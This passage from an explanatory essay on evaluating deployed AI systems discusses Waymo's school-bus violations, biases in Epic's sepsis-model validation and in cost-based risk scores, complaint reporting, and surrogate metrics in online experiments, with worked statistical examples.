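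According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, and the cameras in Austin worked as before, there were roughly 20 school weeks without a recorded pass. The 3/*n* rule then gives an upper bound of 0.15 passes a week, a tenth of the 1.5 a week in the district's letter. This would be good evidence of improvement in Austin, though we could infer little from it about places where nobody films the buses.

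### Why the crash record did not reveal the fault

Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touched its car, and none of the illegal passes led to a collision. If anything, the passes lowered the crash rate very slightly by adding miles.

A few collisions would not have stood out either. If each illegal pass had a one in 1,000 chance of injuring a child, the 24 passes in Austin would produce 0.024 expected injuries, too few to notice beside the about 180 injury crashes in Waymo's record. The same would be true if the risk were ten times as high.

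The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the passes were safe. With no collisions in 24 passes, the upper bound on the chance of a collision per pass is about 3/24, or one in eight. The true risk is surely much lower. Austin ISD issued more than 7,000 violations to drivers of all kinds between August and January, and NHTSA counts 36 children killed by other vehicles near school buses nationwide from 2014 to 2023. But a regulator could not reasonably wait for enough injuries to measure the risk precisely.

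On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked car near her school, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and its model estimates that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the crash record includes a case in which the car did better than an attentive human would have, but omits 24 cases in which Waymo's cars broke the law. NHTSA is investigating the crash separately.

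When Fox 7 Austin asked about the buses, a Waymo spokesperson first said its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That may be true, but that comparison averages over all pedestrians and streets, and the district was asking specifically about school buses.

The crash record was still relevant to the district's demand. Waymo's injury crash rate in Austin is 0.52 per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.25. If a ban during school-run hours moved 100,000 miles a week from Waymo to human drivers, it might cause about one extra injury crash a month. This assumes that the benchmark holds at those hours and that people would make the same trips by car. Waymo had a reasonable argument against a total ban, but not against a narrower precaution, such as requiring two remote workers to agree before a car passes a bus.

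### Camera records as measurement and complaint

Every Austin ISD bus carries several cameras. When software detects a possible violation, it sends the footage to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff discard clips that do not seem to show an offence. The district's police make the final decision and mail any citation to the vehicle's owner.

The recording is a direct measurement, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone was frightened or whether the bus driver noticed. The NTSB could use video to reconstruct who had stopped and who had passed. However, people judge whether each clip shows an offence. The district also used the total to demand that Waymo act, so the records served as a complaint, though a better documented one than most.

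A confirmed illegal pass of a school bus is an outcome measure of whether Waymo's cars obey school-bus law, but a proxy for whether they injure children. It is a useful proxy because such passes happen often enough to be counted.

The records don't show how often Waymo's cars meet stopped school buses. At 1.5 passes a week, the cars in Austin pass 1.5% of the stopped buses they meet if they meet 100 a week, and 0.15% if they meet 1,000. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief claims that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week across the country and have a better record around them than human drivers, but he gives no rate for the cars or the drivers. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had met a stopped bus, and the answer would allow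 a fair comparison.

Austin ISD also made an unfair comparison. Its police pointed out that about 98% of drivers who received one violation did not receive a second, whereas Waymo received 24. But Waymo's total covers a whole fleet, and most individual drivers would avoid a second violation even if they learned nothing from the first, because they rarely meet a stopped school bus. The district was right that a software fault can recur in every car until somebody fixes it.

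### Why disengagements compare companies badly

Before companies had driverless miles to report, people often compared them by disengagements. California required companies that tested self-driving cars with a safety driver to report disengagements each year. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing these reports with reports on system failures, hard braking and vehicles stuck in the road.

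The old figures depended on how cautious the safety drivers were. Suppose two companies test identical cars over the same distance, and each company's cars need a human to take over five times. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they do so 100 times. The other tells its drivers to wait, and they take over ten times. The first company looks ten times worse, although its testing is probably safer. Real companies also tested on different roads, so one that used quiet streets could report a better number than one that drove through city centres.

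Publishing the figures gave companies a reason to discourage takeovers, another example of Goodhart's law. A company can still use disengagements to compare two versions of its own software if the routes, drivers and instructions stay the same.

Counts of human takeovers are even less useful when nobody is at the wheel. On 12 January the Waymo car asked for help but kept control of the driving, so there was no takeover to count. Counting requests for help would not have revealed the error either, because the car was right to ask and the mistake was in the answer it received.

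### What the number of complaints means

The number of complaints about a fault is the product of three factors:

complaints = incidents × chance that someone notices × chance that they report it

Suppose 100 incidents happen each month, somebody notices half of them, and one in ten of those people reports it. The operator receives five complaints. Any of the following changes doubles the number of complaints.

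| Situation | Incidents | Noticed | Reported if noticed | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| More harm | 200 | 50% | 10% | 10 |
| More attention, for example after a news story | 100 | 100% | 10% | 10 |
| A simpler complaint form | 100 | 50% | 20% | 10 |

In Austin, the number of known passes rose from zero to 12 when the district reviewed its footage. Most of the rise came from finding passes that had already happened. The bus drivers had reported none of them. They may have seen no reason to report another car when thousands of human drivers were passing school buses illegally.

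Sorting complaints by incident date instead of report date helps separate new harm from new attention. It doesn't help if people never report older incidents, so an operator should also check a random sample of ordinary trips for faults nobody has reported.

Asking everyone for feedback creates a different distortion. A participant told Rao and colleagues that perhaps only unhappy people would answer. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users are unhappy, and that 20% of them answer, compared with 2% of the others. Ten unhappy users and 19 happy ones then answer, so 34% of the answers are unhappy when only 5% of users are. If the number of unhappy users doubles the next month, their share of the answers rises to 53%. The survey greatly exaggerates the problem in both months but correctly shows that it grew, as long as people's willingness to answer stays the same.

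Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a more systematic way of using complaints. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences to an administrator, who could be the operator, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns, and some patterns lead to action. The proposal is partly modelled on the US reporting system for vaccine side effects, where unusually many reports of one condition can prompt further research. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

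Their main argument is that users and bystanders notice problems that developers did not think to test for. People already report some of these problems on social media, as they did with the flattering ChatGPT update, but funny or shocking faults get more attention there. A robotaxi driving past schoolchildren makes a striking video, so a proper reporting system would be more valuable for faults that probably don't, such as a robotaxi regularly stopping too far from the kerb for wheelchair users.

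Such a system would still miss whatever people fail to report, as the Austin bus drivers did. Reports alone also cannot show how common a fault is. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of ChatGPT forum posts that found growing use of the chatbot for emotional support, but could not show how many users this involved without data on overall use.

Comparing two sources can give a rough estimate of the incidents that both missed. NHTSA asked Waymo how it first learned of each school-bus incident, and told it to count complaints, field reports and citations separately even when they concerned the same event. Suppose cameras caught 20 passes, Waymo's monitoring caught 15, and ten were in both sets. The monitoring caught half of the passes the cameras caught. If it also caught half of all passes, there were 30 in total, and both sources missed five. The true total would be higher if both sources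 tended to catch the same obvious cases, such as a car passing a bus in daylight on a clear road.

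## Hospital risk scores and misleading outcome records

Hospital records of illness are less independent of the software that predicts illness than crash records are of a car's software. A warning may lead a doctor to prevent the illness, or to order the tests and drugs that later count as evidence of it. Some records filed as outcomes measure something other than illness, such as the cost of a patient's care. A hospital that checks a risk score against such records can reject a useful model or keep a poor one.

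### The 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want as much warning as possible. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's medical record. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Epic's software accounted for 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget.

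Hundreds of US hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis prediction model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Their main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model achieved 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

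With alerts set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. A warning could have helped most for patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. The model identified only 183 of these patients, or one for every 38 hospitalisations it flagged.

Epic's better figures came partly from a different definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls its definition, which was based on billing codes alone, imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

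### How a successful alert lowers its measured accuracy

Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis if a hospital had no alert. The alert flags 60 of them in advance, and treatment prevents sepsis in 30 of those 60. The hospital's records then show 70 cases, of which the alert flagged 30.

| | Without the treatment that followed alerts | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 100 | 70 |
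| Flagged beforehand | 60 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Sensitivity (share of cases flagged) | 60% | 43% |

The measured sensitivity is 43%, although the true figure is 60%. Better treatment makes the error larger. If treatment prevented sepsis in all 60 flagged patients, the records would contain only the 40 missed cases, and the measured sensitivity would be zero.

The prevented cases also look like false alarms. If the alert flagged 300 patients, 60 of them (20%) were heading for sepsis, but the records show sepsis in only 30 (10%). Nobody can tell which 30 of the other 270 avoided sepsis because of the alert.

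Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity differed from its true value by about 40%, although the model had not changed. A hospital that mistook the measured decline for a real one might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

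This error probably explains little of the poor result in 2021. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) that the earlier study had removed the hospitalisations in which Epic's model could generate alerts. They found a problem at the same medical centre that makes a model look better than it is.

### How a model borrows the doctor's suspicion

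A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture to look for microbes, or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when the body is under severe strain. These orders go into the record the model reads, and the first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input. The score can therefore rise because the doctor already suspects sepsis, a problem researchers call *label leakage*.

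Leakage can produce the same 60% sensitivity with very little benefit. Suppose doctors order blood cultures for 50 of 100 patients before the records show sepsis, and the model flags all 50 because of the orders. It also flags ten of the other 50 patients. Its measured sensitivity is 60%, but only ten of its 60 alerts gave the doctors new information.

Kamran and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's model on 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020. They calculated its accuracy three times, each time with an earlier cut-off for the scores they included.

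| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order that suggested treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient developed sepsis, so it barely measures early warning. In the last row, the model did no better than guessing. The cut-off matters for most patients, because in 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, staff had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

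The last drop reflects both borrowed suspicion and the smaller amount of information a model has early in a stay. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. When they moved the cut-off back to the first order, the simple model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If predicting earlier lowered both models' AUC by the same amount, it accounts for 0.09 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost, and borrowed suspicion for perhaps 0.06.

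### Epic's second version

The results above are for the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different statistical method and which hospitals can train on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version to predict sepsis, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

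Independent tests show a clear improvement. In 2025, Currey and Tarabichi reported an AUC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old one in one hospital's emergency department. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the alert threshold separately in each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

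| Health system | AUC before the patient met sepsis criteria | AUC before clinicians acted | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 20% |

The second column of figures is the most encouraging, because accuracy hardly fell when the researchers counted only scores produced before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures. On the same visits, the first version's AUC before sepsis ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

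Most of the alerts were still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but not make them more accurate.

The last column matters because the new version is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. The study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria before the model could give a usable score. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

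A more awkward problem is that the study's criteria for sepsis depend partly on what staff do, which an alert can influence. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. The researchers counted an infection as suspected if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If a patient's organs are failing for another reason and an alert prompts the doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the records will show sepsis and the alert will be counted as correct. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognises or treats is not counted as a case.

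Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They take some reassurance from the rate of recorded sepsis, which did not change with the new version. But all four systems had already been using alerts from the old version, so the comparison does not include a hospital without alerts. The rate could also have stayed steady because the alerts prevented some cases and added a similar number of doubtful ones to the records.

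Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided both of these errors by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran the second version during 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals between March and August 2024. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, similar to the results from hospitals where staff saw alerts. The alerts' effect on the records is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the good results at those hospitals.

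Even when a model runs silently, its scores can still reflect doctors' suspicion of sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotics, the AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, it fell to 0.75. They conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis, which fits the first result better than the second. Precision rose in the lactate analysis, so the patients it covered probably had sepsis more often and may have been harder to tell apart. That would explain some of the drop even if the scores did not reflect doctors' suspicion.

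The definition of sepsis also changed the results. Among the same patients, Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 cases with Sepsis-3, 3,881 with a definition designed for public health surveillance and 2,366 with one based on the US government's quality measure. The AUCs were 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. A vendor and a hospital could therefore report quite different accuracy for the same model without either making a mistake.

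Even the recorded time of onset may be too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. In the four health systems, the new version's typical warning came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before onset, so these clinicians might already have suspected sepsis before some of its early warnings. But doctors on a busy ward may well be slower than doctors reading a case description. Among the patients the model correctly flagged, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff placed their first relevant order.

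The second version is clearly better at ranking patients by risk. None of these tests was designed to find out whether fewer patients died.

### Health spending recorded as health need

A sepsis diagnosis is at least about illness, even when it is made late or depends on the doctor's orders. Other risk scores predict how much a patient's care will cost, and health systems use them to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Spending reflects how much care people use, so it is a usage statistic and, for this purpose, only a proxy for need.

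*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score of this kind. The software covered 70 million patients a year in the United States, according to *dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study. The researchers compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score were, using measures such as the number of active chronic conditions. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill.

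At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Only 17.7% of the patients who qualified for extra help were Black. If Black and white patients with the same score had been equally sick, the figure would have been 46.5%.

The software could produce this gap without data on anyone's race. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Suppose two people each need $10,000 of care next year. One receives all of it, while the other lives far from a clinic, cannot take time off work and so receives only $7,000 worth. A perfect model of spending predicts $10,000 for the first and $7,000 for the second. If extra help goes to people with predicted costs above $8,000, only the first gets it, although the second may need it more.

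Checking these predictions against the spending records would reveal no error, because both are accurate. A larger dataset or a silent trial would not help either, since the model would still predict spending rather than health. The researchers could see the problem only because they compared the score with a separate measure of health.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with them on a new label that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The new label reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, or by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. Most of the bias therefore came from the choice of label and could be removed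 without replacing the whole system. It is less clear how many health systems have since changed their label.

### Silent scores and hold-out groups

The simplest way to keep an alert from affecting the results of its own test is to calculate scores without showing them to anyone, as Mass General Brigham did. A silent test works best before launch, when no patient loses a warning they would otherwise have had. It is much harder to arrange after launch. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

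After launch, a hospital can withhold the alerts for a randomly chosen *hold-out group* of patients while the software still scores them. Their records show what happens without the alert, so they give an unbiased estimate of its sensitivity. Comparing deaths in the two groups also shows whether the alert helps patients, which a silent test cannot show. Staff may apply what they learn from the alerts to patients in the hold-out group, so it can be better to randomise whole wards or, as in the Kenyan trial, clinicians.

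A hold-out group has to be large to give a precise estimate of a model's sensitivity. Suppose 3% of patients develop sepsis and the hospital withholds alerts for 1,000 patients. About 30 of them would develop sepsis. If the model had flagged 18 of those 30, its estimated sensitivity would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 75%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 370 sepsis cases, and so more than 12,000 patients without alerts.

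Withholding the alert may harm those patients. If it would have prevented 30% of cases, as in the first example, about 110 people would develop sepsis because the hospital withheld it. Withholding an alert that prevents no cases does them no harm and spares staff many false alarms. The ethical case for a hold-out group is therefore strongest when a hospital first introduces an alert and does not know whether it works. Ansari and colleagues warn that the case weakens once clinicians rely on the alert and it becomes part of standard care.

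They propose correcting the records statistically instead. In their formula, rewritten here in numbers of patients, the true sensitivity is

1 − missed cases / (recorded cases + prevented cases)

For the first example, this gives 1 − 40/(70 + 30), or 60%. The hospital knows the 40 and the 70 but has to estimate the 30 cases it prevented. It can multiply the number of extra patients treated because of the alert by the average reduction in their risk. If 100 extra patients received treatment and their risk fell by an average of 30 percentage points, the treatment prevented 30 cases.

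This method does not withhold alerts from anyone, but its result depends on the estimate of how well the treatment works. The estimated sensitivity would be 56% if treatment reduced risk by 20 points, and 65% if it reduced risk by 45 points. Estimating this reduction from ordinary records requires data on everything that affects both who gets treated and who falls ill, and no test can confirm that nothing is missing. The method also assumes a single prediction per patient or stay, so it does not yet suit a model that updates its score every 15 minutes.

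### Comparing wards or periods

Hospitals often compare patients before and after they introduce an alert, because they don't have to withhold the alert from anyone and can use data they already have. Dutta and colleagues describe one such study of Epic's sepsis model, by Cull and colleagues (2023), in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. That figure may overstate the benefit, because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking for sepsis tend to find milder cases, which are less likely to be fatal.

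Finding milder cases can lower the death rate without saving anyone. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases of sepsis and 20 deaths in one year. The next year, it introduces an alert and finds 50 more patients with mild sepsis, all of whom would have recovered anyway. There are still 20 deaths, but the death rate has fallen from 20% to 13%. Counting deaths among all admitted patients avoids this error, though any effect of the alert is then harder to detect because most of those patients never had sepsis.

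Comparing periods also mixes the effect of the alert with the effects of other changes, such as in the season, the staff or the available treatments. Comparing wards during the same months accounts for the season, but wards have different patients. Introducing the alert in some wards before others, in random order, makes the comparison fairer and only delays the alert for the later wards. With few wards, however, chance differences between them can still be large.

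*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes two studies of a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The studies gave very different results. The cluster-randomised trial used an assistive version of the tool, while the before-and-after study, which had a weaker design, used a directive version. Study design may therefore not fully explain the difference in results. The way staff receive a prediction can matter as much as its accuracy, so a disappointing outcome does not prove that the model is inaccurate.

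### Chart review and labels tied to need

Researchers judge automatic definitions of sepsis against physicians' reviews of patients' records. A reviewer can notice sepsis that nobody treated, or decide that a patient who received antibiotics never had it. Reviewers should not know the model's scores, since an alert could influence them as it influences the treating doctor. Even a careful reviewer can't identify the cases that treatment prevented.

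The main drawback is the time physicians must spend, because missed cases are rare. In Dutta and colleagues' study, at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases. This leaves about 1,000 missed cases among 156,000 unflagged visits, or one in 150, so a physician who read 300 of those records at random would expect to find two. A hospital can review more efficiently by oversampling patients with scores just below the threshold or with unexplained organ failure, as long as it corrects for this when it calculates the rate. Dutta and colleagues read 35 records, which was enough to catch gross errors in their data but not to measure how often the definitions were wrong.

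The label for a score that allocates extra help should measure the need for that help. The number of chronic conditions is a better label than spending, but it has a weaker form of the same fault. A condition appears in the records only after someone diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor will seem healthier than they are. A health system could check for this by measuring blood pressure and blood sugar in a random sample of its members, including those who have not visited for years. It would have to pay for the tests and persuade people to come, and those who decline may be the people whose needs the records miss.

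## Using the three kinds of signal in one decision

Even a valid outcome measure may cover too few people to settle a decision, while usage statistics cover every user. Suppose a company is testing an update to a chatbot that advises people about their medicines. It gives the update to 100,000 randomly chosen users and keeps another 100,000 on the current version. It counts everyone's sessions for a month, then follows up 2,000 people in each group to find out whether acting on the advice harmed them.

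| Measure | Current version | Update | Difference | Standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user (100,000 per group) | 10.0 | 10.2 | +0.2 | 0.067 | 3.0 |
| People harmed (2,000 per group) | 1.0% | 1.2% | +0.2 points | 0.33 points | 0.6 |

The standard error is the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. For sessions, which vary between users with a standard deviation of 15, it is 15 × √(2/100,000), or 0.067. Dividing a difference by its standard error gives *z*, and by convention the difference is statistically clear if *z* is above about 1.96 or below about −1.96. The rise in sessions is therefore clear, but the rise in harm, 24 people instead of 20, could easily be due to chance.

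### Why an equal-weight score favours usage

Suppose the company gives usage and harm equal weight by subtracting the harm *z* from the usage *z*. The score is 3.0 − 0.6 = 2.4, which favours the launch. A purely random score would have a standard deviation of √2, so 2.4 is equivalent to a single *z* of about 1.7, which just passes a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Equal weights do not give the signals equal influence on the score, because *z* depends on how many people the company measured. If the company had followed up all 100,000 people in each group and found the same percentages, the *z* for harm would have been 4.3 and the score −1.3, and it would have rejected the update. A company using this score can therefore make a harmful update look better by following up fewer people.

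A small *z* is not evidence of safety. The 95% interval for the change in harm runs from 0.45 points lower to 0.85 points higher. If a million people used the update, that would mean anything from 4,500 fewer people harmed to 8,500 more. If the update really raises harm from 1.0% to 1.2%, a follow-up of 2,000 people per group has only about a 9% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, each group needs

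*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of harm. With 0.010 and 0.012, *n* is about 43,000. The company has already exposed 100,000 people to the update, so it could reach this number by contacting more of them, without putting anyone else at risk.

### When a proxy may stand in for an outcome

A company that cannot afford such a follow-up may hope to infer the outcome from something it already counts. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for this in 1989, and Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, build on it. Let *W* be the version a person receives, *S* the proxy and *Y* the outcome. The proxy is a valid surrogate if

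P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

In words, once we know someone's value on the proxy, also knowing which version they received doesn't help us predict their outcome. For the chatbot, people with the same number of sessions would have to suffer harm equally often with either version. That is implausible, because an update can make the advice worse without changing how often people ask for it.

A strong correlation between proxy and outcome does not satisfy the condition. The best-known demonstration is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die, and in the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress these beats. Patients entered CAST only after a trial run had shown that a drug suppressed their extra beats, and were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported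 that over an average follow-up of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

The extra beats probably predicted death largely because they were a sign of a damaged heart. Suppressing them did not repair the damage, and the drugs could cause dangerous rhythms of their own. A doctor who watched only the heart monitor would have seen fewer extra beats, and the treatment would have appeared to be working.

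A proxy can also fail even when a change affects the outcome only through the proxy, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. Suppose people with more free time use a service more and are also more likely to keep their subscription. A notification raises a busy person's use from four sessions a week to five. Someone who has five sessions without a notification probably has more free time than the busy person, and so is more likely to stay. An analyst who overlooks this will attribute the effect of free time to the sessions and overestimate the benefit of notifications. In the worst case, called the *surrogate paradox*, short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

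### The surrogate index

Several proxies together may satisfy Prentice's condition better than one. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertisements. People who click on an informative advertisement often buy the product, but clickbait attracts clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Time spent on the seller's website would help to distinguish the two.

A *surrogate index* combines such proxies to predict the outcome. It requires data from an experiment in which the outcome is not yet known, and older records that contain the proxies and the outcome but not the treatment.

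1. Use the older records to fit a model that predicts the outcome from the proxies and from people's background characteristics.
2. Apply the model to everyone in the experiment.
3. Compare the average prediction for the treated group with that for the control group.

In the simplest case, this means multiplying the effect on each proxy by its weight in the model and adding the results. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by four points and reading scores by two. If each mathematics point predicts a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each reading point predicts one 1 percentage point higher, the index predicts that the graduation rate will rise by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

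The prediction is correct on average under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: treatment does not depend on anything that affects the results, apart from recorded background characteristics. Random assignment guarantees this.
- *Surrogacy*: the proxies together satisfy Prentice's condition.
- *Comparability*: the same proxy values predict the same outcome in the experiment as in the older records.

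Researchers cannot check from the two data sets whether surrogacy and comparability hold, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on an experiment whose long-term result they knew, a job training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. They built the index from records of three other Californian sites and used it to try to predict the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

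| Estimate | Increase in average employment rate |
|---|---|
| Measured over nine years | 6.4 points |
| Surrogate index, using the first three months | 1.1 points |
| Surrogate index, using the first 18 months | 6.1 points |
| Effect during the first 18 months, assumed to last | 11.7 points |

The index was very accurate with 18 months of data, while extending the early effect would have nearly doubled the estimated benefit. With only three months of data, the index missed most of the effect, and only the nine-year result could show which version to trust. The test was also slightly easier than a real forecast, because the first 18 months make up a sixth of the nine years. Comparability did not hold exactly, because people in Riverside later had an employment rate about one percentage point lower than people elsewhere with the same early results.

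The accuracy depended heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the same 18 months of data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. An operator could then at least use an index that had worked for similar changes.

### Tests of surrogates in online experiments

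Online companies can test surrogates much more often than labour economists can. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. It used the first 14 days of a metric to predict the metric's 63-day average, then compared the conclusions drawn from the predicted and actual averages.

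The short and long measurements led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time. This agreement is less impressive because about 79% of the versions had no clear effect after 63 days, so always concluding "no clear effect" would have matched the long measurement in those cases. The figures for launches are more informative. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also had a clear benefit in the full measurement. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions with a clear benefit in the full measurement, and none that proved clearly worse.

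Netflix may benefit overall from tests that take two weeks instead of nine, even though they miss a third of the improvements. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53% more short tests would make up for the missed gains. But their surrogate was an early reading of the outcome itself, so the study provides little evidence about other kinds of proxy, such as session counts used to estimate harm.

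*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. They named three exceptions: changes to signals of content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. The paper lists several cases involving quality in which the effect changed sign.

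| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality signals from a group's ranking | Activity rose within a month, with about 0.4% more impressions | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in the comparison group after three months |

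The experts may be right that reversals are rare, but their evidence is incomplete. Platforms run few long experiments and tend to stop those with very bad early results, so they learn less about how the effects of harmful changes develop. They also usually measure the long-term outcome with a business metric such as active users, so agreement between seven-day and six-month activity is not evidence that either reflects users' welfare.

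One participant gave an example of Goodhart's law. Engagement on day seven may have predicted engagement on day 60 in past experiments. A team that sends everyone a notification every seven days will raise day-seven engagement without necessarily changing day-60 engagement.

Surrogate indices can also make estimates look more certain than they are. Sigerson and colleagues warn that confidence intervals for these indices are often much narrower than those for the real outcome, because they ignore the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. Participants thought it safer to estimate the relation between proxy and outcome from past experiments than from ordinary records. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, methods based on ordinary records sometimes got even the direction of the effect wrong.

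Chance differences between groups in past experiments can also make clicks look like a better surrogate for retention than they are. If the treated group in one experiment happens to contain unusually enthusiastic users, both their clicks and their retention will be high, even if the change had no effect. Across many experiments, such accidents make the two effects appear related. To avoid this, an analyst can randomly split the users of each experiment in half and compare the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on retention in the other. The true effects are the same in both halves, but because the halves contain different users, an accident in one does not affect the measurement in the other.

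### Correcting an automated grader with a checked sample

Naveed and colleagues call for more work on validating proxies, which can take fairly little effort when the proxy is an automated grader. Suppose a grader marks 100,000 of the medicines chatbot's answers and flags 4.0% as unsafe. Pharmacists and the grader then both check another 1,000 answers chosen at random.

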